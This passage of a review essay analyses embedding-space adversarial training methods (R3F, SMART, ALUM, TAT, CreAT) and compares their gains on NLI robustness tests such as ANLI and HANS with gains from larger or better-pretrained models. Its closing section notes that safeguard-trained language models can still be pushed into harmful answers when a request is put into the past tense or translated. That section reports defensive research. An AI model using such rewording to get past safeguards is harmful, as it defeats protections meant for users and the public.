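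*Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* cites these experiments as showing that R3F outperforms both FreeLB and SMART, and therefore uses only R3F as a baseline. The evidence that R3F outperforms FreeLB is weak, because Aghajanyan and colleagues compared the best of their ten R3F runs with FreeLB scores that were medians of five. R3F's median score is higher than FreeLB's on MNLI, RTE and QNLI, and lower on QQP, CoLA and SST-2.

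It is even harder to explain how such small shifts can affect training when they are random noise. By the approximation above, the average R3F penalty is 10⁻¹⁰ times the trace of G. Even at the largest weight that Aghajanyan and colleagues tried, 5, the trace would have to be about two million for the weighted penalty to reach 0.001.

Dropout could explain part of the effect. The published description of R3F does not specify whether the clean and noisy inputs pass through the network with the same units switched off. If they do not, the two predictions will differ mainly because of dropout, and the penalty will train the model to give consistent predictions whichever units are switched off. The same could apply to SMART and ALUM. Running R3F with the noise set to zero would test this. Dropout is unlikely to explain all of the effect, because it would not by itself explain why VAT beats random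 noise on HANS and AddSent.

### Transfer to other languages

XNLI provides another comparison between random noise and adversarial training. It contains the same NLI test translated into 15 languages, and models learn the task from English examples only. The base model is XLM-R large, pretrained on text in many languages.

| Training | Average over 15 languages | English | Swahili | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
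| XLM-R, standard | 80.9% | 89.1% | 73.9% | 73.8% |
| R3F | 81.2% | 89.4% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| R4F | 81.4% | 89.6% | 72.7% | 73.9% |
| TAT | 81.7% | 89.3% | 74.1% | 75.1% |

TAT gains 0.8 points over standard training, while R3F and R4F, which use random noise, gain 0.3 and 0.5. Pereira and colleagues point out that TAT does particularly well on languages unlike English, such as Urdu. Swahili and Urdu account for more than half of TAT's lead over R4F, and R4F is ahead in English, French, German and Russian. The R3F and R4F results are averages of five runs by a different team, and Pereira and colleagues do not say how many runs the TAT score represents. TAT's 0.3-point lead over R4F is therefore weak evidence that the adversarial search helps.

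### Examples on which people disagree

SMART and TAT both help most on ambiguous MNLI pairs, where fewer of the five annotators agreed on a label. Jiang and colleagues found that SMART was more accurate than standard RoBERTa at every level of agreement, and that its predicted probabilities were closer to the split among the annotators. Pereira and colleagues found that TAT's extra gain on ambiguous pairs was largest in genres that the training data did not cover.

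Larger gains in points on ambiguous pairs are partly to be expected, because models make more mistakes on them. Neither team reports what share of the errors its method removed in each group. Less confident predictions alone could also explain a better match with the annotators' split.

The penalty itself gives another reason to expect this pattern. With two labels, let p be the predicted probability of one of them and Δz the change in its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), caused by a shift. The KL penalty is then approximately

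½ · p(1 − p) · (Δz)²

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model assigns a probability of 50% and about 0.01 when it assigns 99%. For the same change in log-odds, the penalty is therefore about 25 times as strong at 50%, so it acts mostly on examples where the model is uncertain. The same holds for random shifts, so we would expect any penalty of this kind to produce larger gains on ambiguous examples. Comparing R3F with SMART on the same groups of examples would show whether the adversarial search adds anything.

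## Comparison with larger and better pretrained models

On MNLI, ANLI and HellaSwag, switching to a better pretrained model raises scores much more than embedding-space adversarial training does. With the same fine-tuning data, RoBERTa-large scores 5.7 points higher than BERT-large on the ANLI test, while ALUM and SMART each add about two points to RoBERTa's score. But on ANLI, adversarial training raises BERT-base's score about as much as tripling the number of parameters alone does.

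### Three kinds of gain on one scale

Comparing BERT and RoBERTa models can separate the effect of size from that of pretraining. BERT-base has 110 million parameters and BERT-large has 340 million, but both were pretrained on the same text. RoBERTa-large has 355 million parameters and the same design as BERT-large, but it was pretrained on about twelve times as much text. Some details of the pretraining procedure also changed, so the amount of text may not explain the whole difference between RoBERTa-large and BERT-large. The table shows how many points the larger size and the changed pretraining each add.

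| Test | Embedding-space training on BERT-base | From BERT-base to BERT-large | From BERT-large to RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 1.7 (TAT) | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| ANLI, with its training set | 2.3 (ALUM) | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| HANS | 10.4 (TAT) | 18.1 | 7.9 |
| HellaSwag, development set | 3.7 (ALUM) | 7.2 | 38.3 |

The MNLI and HANS figures for size and pretraining come from *Generalization in NLI* by Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), who fine-tuned all the models with the same code. The ANLI size comparison comes from *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023). The ANLI pretraining comparison comes from Nie and colleagues and uses the corrected RoBERTa score of 55.0%.

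The exception is HANS, where TAT's reported gain is larger than the gain from replacing BERT-large with RoBERTa-large but smaller than the gain from replacing BERT-base with BERT-large.

RoBERTa's 5.7-point lead over BERT-large on ANLI comes mostly from round 1, which people wrote to fool BERT. RoBERTa leads by 16.4 points on that round, but by less than one point on rounds 2 and 3, which people wrote to fool RoBERTa. DeBERTa-large allows a fairer comparison because no ANLI writer targeted it. Like BERT and RoBERTa, it is an encoder, a model that reads a whole text at once and turns it into vectors for a classifier. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-large and BERT-large on ANLI and MNLI. Weighted by the number of examples in each round, DeBERTa scored 67.7% and BERT 49.2%, and DeBERTa led by 17 to 20 points in every round. This even lead is consistent with DeBERTa being harder to fool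 in general. By contrast, SMART and ALUM improved RoBERTa only on the rounds written to fool it.

These scores do not show how much of DeBERTa's lead comes from its architecture, which keeps each word's content and position in separate vectors, and how much from its pretraining.

On HellaSwag, pretraining matters far more than anything else in the table. A language model wrote the test's wrong endings, and an algorithm, rather than a human adversary, selected those that a classifier based on BERT-large misclassified as real. This puts BERT at a disadvantage, which may explain part of RoBERTa's lead.

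Liu and colleagues list scores of 46.7% for BERT-large, 85.0% for RoBERTa-large and 95.7% for people. BERT-base reached 44.0% with ALUM, still below BERT-large. ALUM raised RoBERTa-large's score by 1.2 points on the development set but only 0.4 on the test set.

Adversarial fine-tuning alone helps even less on HellaSwag. Wu and colleagues found that FreeLB raised BERT-base's score from 39.4% to 39.8% and that SMART lowered it to 39.2%. With a larger step size, FreeLB scored 36.6%, so poor settings can lower the score by more than the method raises it.

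### A small model in place of a larger one

The strongest argument for the method is that it can make a small model perform as well as a larger one. Pereira and colleagues found that BERT-base trained with TAT averaged 82.8 on the official GLUE test sets, compared with 82.4 for BERT-large and 80.0 for BERT-base, both with standard training.

TAT's small lead over BERT-large comes mainly from two tasks with little training data. It scored 88.2% to BERT-large's 85.4% on MRPC, and 89.7 to 87.6 on STS-B. On MNLI, BERT-large was ahead by 0.9 points on familiar genres and 1.1 on unfamiliar ones. One would expect this pattern if TAT mainly reduces overfitting. The scores for standard training come from the public leaderboard, so differences in tuning could also have contributed.

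An update with TAT takes about 2.3 times as much computation as a standard one, and BERT-large has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base, so fine-tuning BERT-base with TAT takes roughly as much computation as fine-tuning BERT-large without it. Once trained, BERT-base needs only about a third as much computation as BERT-large for each prediction. TAT may therefore be a good choice for someone who has to run a small model, even though better models exist.

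On HANS, however, BERT-base with TAT does worse than BERT-large. TAT scored 65.8%, whereas Bhargava and colleagues report 72.0% for BERT-large with standard training. They also repeated the experiment with their own training code, and ordinary BERT-base averaged 69% over 16 runs, with a standard deviation of 4 points. That average is higher than TAT's score without any adversarial training, which casts more doubt on TAT's gain. Bhargava and colleagues write that the difference was not due to the model's architecture and that fine-tuning for longer helps on HANS.

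The benefit of size depends on the training code too. With the second implementation, BERT-large scored 77.8%, so its lead over BERT-base fell from 18 points to about 9.

A higher parameter count does not guarantee a better HANS score. Four small versions of BERT, with 4 to 42 million parameters, all scored close to 50%. RoBERTa-base, with 125 million parameters, scored 73.1%, slightly higher than BERT-large's score. ALBERT-base has only 11 million parameters because it uses the same weights in every layer, yet it scored 66.6%. Bhargava and colleagues found that size helped only beyond a certain point.

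### Whether the gains add up

If adversarial training and better pretraining fixed the same mistakes, adversarial training would help less in a stronger model. We can check this with DeBERTa, which two groups have trained adversarially.

*DeBERTa* (2020) used a form of embedding-space adversarial training called SiFT. The paper reports that adversarial training becomes unstable in models with billions of parameters because the lengths of the word vectors vary more, so a shift of a fixed size is large for some words and negligible for others. SiFT rescales the vectors to a common size before shifting them. According to the paper, this improved results substantially, and more so in larger models. But the experiments used SiFT only on the largest DeBERTa model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and only on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, so they don't measure its effect on ANLI.

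Wu and colleagues did test DeBERTa on ANLI, with a method called CreAT. They had noticed that on HellaSwag, the shifts found by ordinary adversarial training raised the loss but changed the encoder's output no more than random noise did. The shifts fooled the classifier on top and left the encoder almost unaffected. CreAT therefore searches for a shift that disturbs both:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ D(y, f(x + δ; θ)) − τ · cos(h(x), h(x + δ)) ]

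Here h is the encoder's output, cos is the cosine similarity between the outputs with and without the shift, and τ sets how much the search concentrates on the encoder. Setting τ = 0 gives the ordinary search. The model then trains on an equal mixture of the losses at x and x + δ.

The next table compares the ANLI results for CreAT and ALUM. Both methods apply their shifts during pretraining, and all the models had standard fine-tuning. The CreAT scores are averages of the three rounds weighted by size, which makes them slightly lower than the published averages. The gains are differences between unrounded scores.

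| Model and method | Without | With | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, ALUM | 47.8% | 50.1% | 2.3 | 4.4% |
| BERT-base, CreAT | 47.1% | 49.3% | 2.3 | 4.3% |
| RoBERTa-large, ALUM | 55.0% | 57.0% | 2.0 | 4.4% |
| DeBERTa-large, CreAT | 67.7% | 68.9% | 1.2 | 3.7% |

The gain in points shrinks as the base model improves, but the share of errors removed stays near 4%. On this evidence, adversarial pretraining still gives a small improvement when the base model has had better ordinary pretraining. The DeBERTa result is the least certain because its gain is only about one standard error if we treat the two scores as coming from separate samples, although each score is an average of five runs.

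CreAT's gains also differ between rounds. BERT-base improved by 4.1 points on round 1, which people wrote against BERT, and by about 1.5 points on each of rounds 2 and 3. DeBERTa improved by 0.9, 0.7 and 1.9 points on the three rounds. Nobody wrote ANLI examples to fool DeBERTa, so its gain is harder to explain as just a change in which examples a model gets wrong. This is slight evidence that the training helps with human-written adversarial examples in general.

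Extra pretraining could explain part of this gain, however. Wu and colleagues did not report ANLI scores for a model with the same amount of additional pretraining but no adversarial shifts, though they did so for BERT-base on other tests. On AdvGLUE, the average score was 35.4% originally, 36.4% after more ordinary pretraining and 39.1% after CreAT, so ordinary pretraining accounts for about a quarter of the gain. On HellaSwag, the corresponding scores were 39.4%, 42.6% and 43.8%, so it accounts for nearly three quarters.

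Wu and colleagues used FreeLB in pretraining, not fine-tuning, and it did not help. The model pretrained with FreeLB scored 42.7% on HellaSwag, almost the same as with ordinary pretraining. On the two versions of PAWS, FreeLB changed accuracy by −0.3 and +0.1 points.

The results for DeBERTa on other tests are mixed. CreAT raised its HellaSwag score from 93.0% to 94.9%, cutting errors by more than a quarter, but again there was no control for extra pretraining. On AdvGLUE, the average rose from 59.1% to 61.1%, but accuracy fell on three of the six parts. It fell by 1.7 and 0.8 points on the two based on MNLI and by 6.9 points on RTE. Even without CreAT, DeBERTa did much better on this benchmark than RoBERTa with SMART, which averaged 52.0%.

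Adversarial pretraining also takes a lot of computation for what it adds. ALUM's extra pretraining of RoBERTa-large took seven days on 32 graphics processors, or about 5,400 processor-hours, for a gain of two points on ANLI. CreAT needed about 1,600 processor-hours for a large model and 480 for a base model. Once developers release such a model, others can use it without repeating the pretraining, but the same is true of DeBERTa, which scores about 13 points higher than RoBERTa on ANLI. In ALUM's favour, continuing RoBERTa's ordinary pretraining had almost no effect on MNLI or SST-2, so it was not a way to get similar gains with less computation.

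### Large language models on ANLI

In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compared large language models with encoders, which most research on NLI robustness still used. They fine-tuned the encoders on all 550,000 SNLI training examples, and three commercial models on only 10,000 of them, through the companies' own services. None of the models were fine-tuned on ANLI examples. The scores are averages of five runs, and the last column is an average across rounds, weighted by their size.

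| Model | SNLI | ANLI R1 | ANLI R2 | ANLI R3 | Whole ANLI test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.6% | 42.9% | 29.4% | 28.3% | 33.2% |
| DeBERTa-large | 93.1% | 53.2% | 41.5% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| Command R | 91.1% | 63.6% | 55.8% | 52.9% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5% | 66.0% | 58.1% | 55.4% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 72.7% | 64.1% | 61.5% | 65.8% |

Gemini and RoBERTa have the same accuracy on SNLI, but Gemini scores 32.6 points higher on ANLI, which is a very large amount of effective robustness. In a similar setting, with no ANLI examples in training, FreeLB raised RoBERTa's ANLI score by 1.2 points. On text from new domains, FreeLB and SMART showed little or no effective robustness.

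Gemini also did better than RoBERTa with SMART or ALUM, even though those models were trained on ANLI's training set and Gemini's fine-tuning data contained none of it. Gemini came within two points of DeBERTa-large trained on ANLI.

The large models' advantage is much smaller on easier tests. Stacey and colleagues used eleven out-of-distribution test sets and counted a set as challenging if fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it. On the six challenging sets, the best encoder averaged 48.4%, while the three large models averaged 59.5% to 65.9%. On the other five, DeBERTa-large averaged 79.5% and GPT-4o-mini 79.6%, and Gemini and Command R were two to three points higher.

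It is unclear how much of the advantage comes from size and how much from pretraining. Stacey and colleagues point out that large language models are bigger than encoders, receive much more pretraining and have had more research attention in recent years. The companies that sell these models do not publish enough detail to separate the effects of these differences.

### When fine-tuning lowers robustness

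Before fine-tuning, the large models did even better on the challenging tests. Stacey and colleagues first prompted them with three worked examples.

| Model | SNLI | Six challenging sets | Five easier sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

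Fine-tuning raised Gemini's accuracy by 10.2 points on SNLI but lowered it by 11.0 points on the challenging sets. The drop resembles the loss of general knowledge that Aghajanyan and colleagues call representational collapse, which SMART and similar methods are meant to limit. If these methods work in large language models as they do in encoders, they might help most with this loss. But customers who fine-tune a closed model cannot try them, because they cannot change its training algorithm.

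Stacey and colleagues changed the training data by replacing up to 15% of the SNLI examples with longer, more complicated ones written by a large model. Gemini's average on the challenging sets rose from 65.9% to 68.7%, and its ANLI score rose by 3.0 points, more than ALUM or SMART added to RoBERTa. GPT-4o-mini's average on the challenging sets rose by 1.3 points, but Command R's fell by 1.2.

### Whether the models had already seen the tests

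ANLI has been public since 2019, so its examples may be in large language models' training data. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and nobody outside the companies that trained the models can rule it out. Some of the 32.6-point gap could therefore come from training on ANLI examples.

This doubt applies less to another of their tests, INLI, which appeared in 2025, after the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini they used. Part of INLI consists of conclusions that a text implies but does not state. GPT-4o-mini got 61.4% of these right, RoBERTa-large 47.7% and DeBERTa-large 45.8%. All of these examples are entailments, so a model could also score higher by choosing that label more often. But GPT-4o-mini was slightly ahead on the rest of INLI too, 80.2% against 78.5% for DeBERTa-large, which makes this explanation less likely. Large language models therefore seem to have a real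 advantage on difficult inference, even if the ANLI scores exaggerate it.

All three commercial models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared. The leading models of 2026 appear to have no published ANLI scores.

### HANS after BERT

Progress on HANS has been slower than on ANLI. The table gives the year in which each score appeared.

| Model | Year | Conditions | HANS |
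|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base with TAT | 2021 | Fine-tuned on MNLI | 65.8% |
| BERT-base | 2021 | Fine-tuned on MNLI, two implementations | 54.0%, 69% |
| RoBERTa-large | 2021 | Fine-tuned on MNLI, two implementations | 80.0%, 82.1% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2024 | Prompted | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | Prompted without examples | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2026 | Fine-tuned on 1,000 MNLI examples | 69.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2026 | Fine-tuned on 1,000 MNLI examples | 72.2% |

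*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports the GPT-4o score and also lists the ChatGPT-3.5 result from an earlier study. GPT-4o did about as well as fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and better than the crowd workers who took the test, but much worse than the linguists. It would probably have scored higher if it had memorised HANS. Min and colleagues tried only one prompt template, so other wording might have given a better result.

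Their experiment also shows how a HANS score can mislead. When they added a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between the sentences, which led the model to reject entailment more often. This bias improves accuracy on HANS because shortcuts lead models to predict too many entailments there.

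The results for Llama and Qwen come from *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Both models have more than twenty times as many parameters as BERT-large, but they were still strongly biased toward predicting entailment. Llama got 99.9% of the entailments right and only 39.2% of the non-entailments. The small amount of training data is probably part of the reason. When Bhargava and colleagues trained small added modules in RoBERTa-large on 1,024 MNLI examples, it scored 57.5% or 67.8%, depending on how they chose the examples. With similar amounts of data, the much larger models scored 2 to 15 points higher.

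Gao and colleagues improved both models by describing the shortcut in words during training. Their method rewards the correct answer when the prompt includes advice to consider the full meaning, and discourages that answer when the prompt includes advice to rely on shared words. The test prompts include neither piece of advice. The method raised Llama's score to 73.1% and Qwen's to 74.7%.

Better pretraining makes a model less likely to rely on word overlap, but fine-tuning can still strengthen this shortcut, even in a large model, if the data encourage it. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on examples in which every entailment repeated words from the premise and no other pair did. Accuracy then fell towards zero on the HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

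### Adversarial training of large language models

Researchers now also use embedding-space adversarial training to stop large language models from giving harmful answers to requests worded to get around their safeguards. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) describes several such methods and adds one that gives more weight to the examples that are hardest for the model. Shifting embeddings is attractive here because it takes less computation than searching for harmful prompts word by word.

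ALUM and CreAT reduced encoders' errors on ANLI by about 4%. It is unknown whether this improvement would carry over to large language models, because there appear to be no published ANLI or HANS scores for large language models trained with embedding-space adversarial training.

Safety research suggests that the training has the same weakness in large models as in small ones. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models still fail when someone puts a harmful request into the past tense or translates it into another language. They attribute this to training sets that cover too little of the range of possible prompts. They used a second model to generate many more varied prompts and then applied embedding shifts to those, which they found much more effective than earlier methods.
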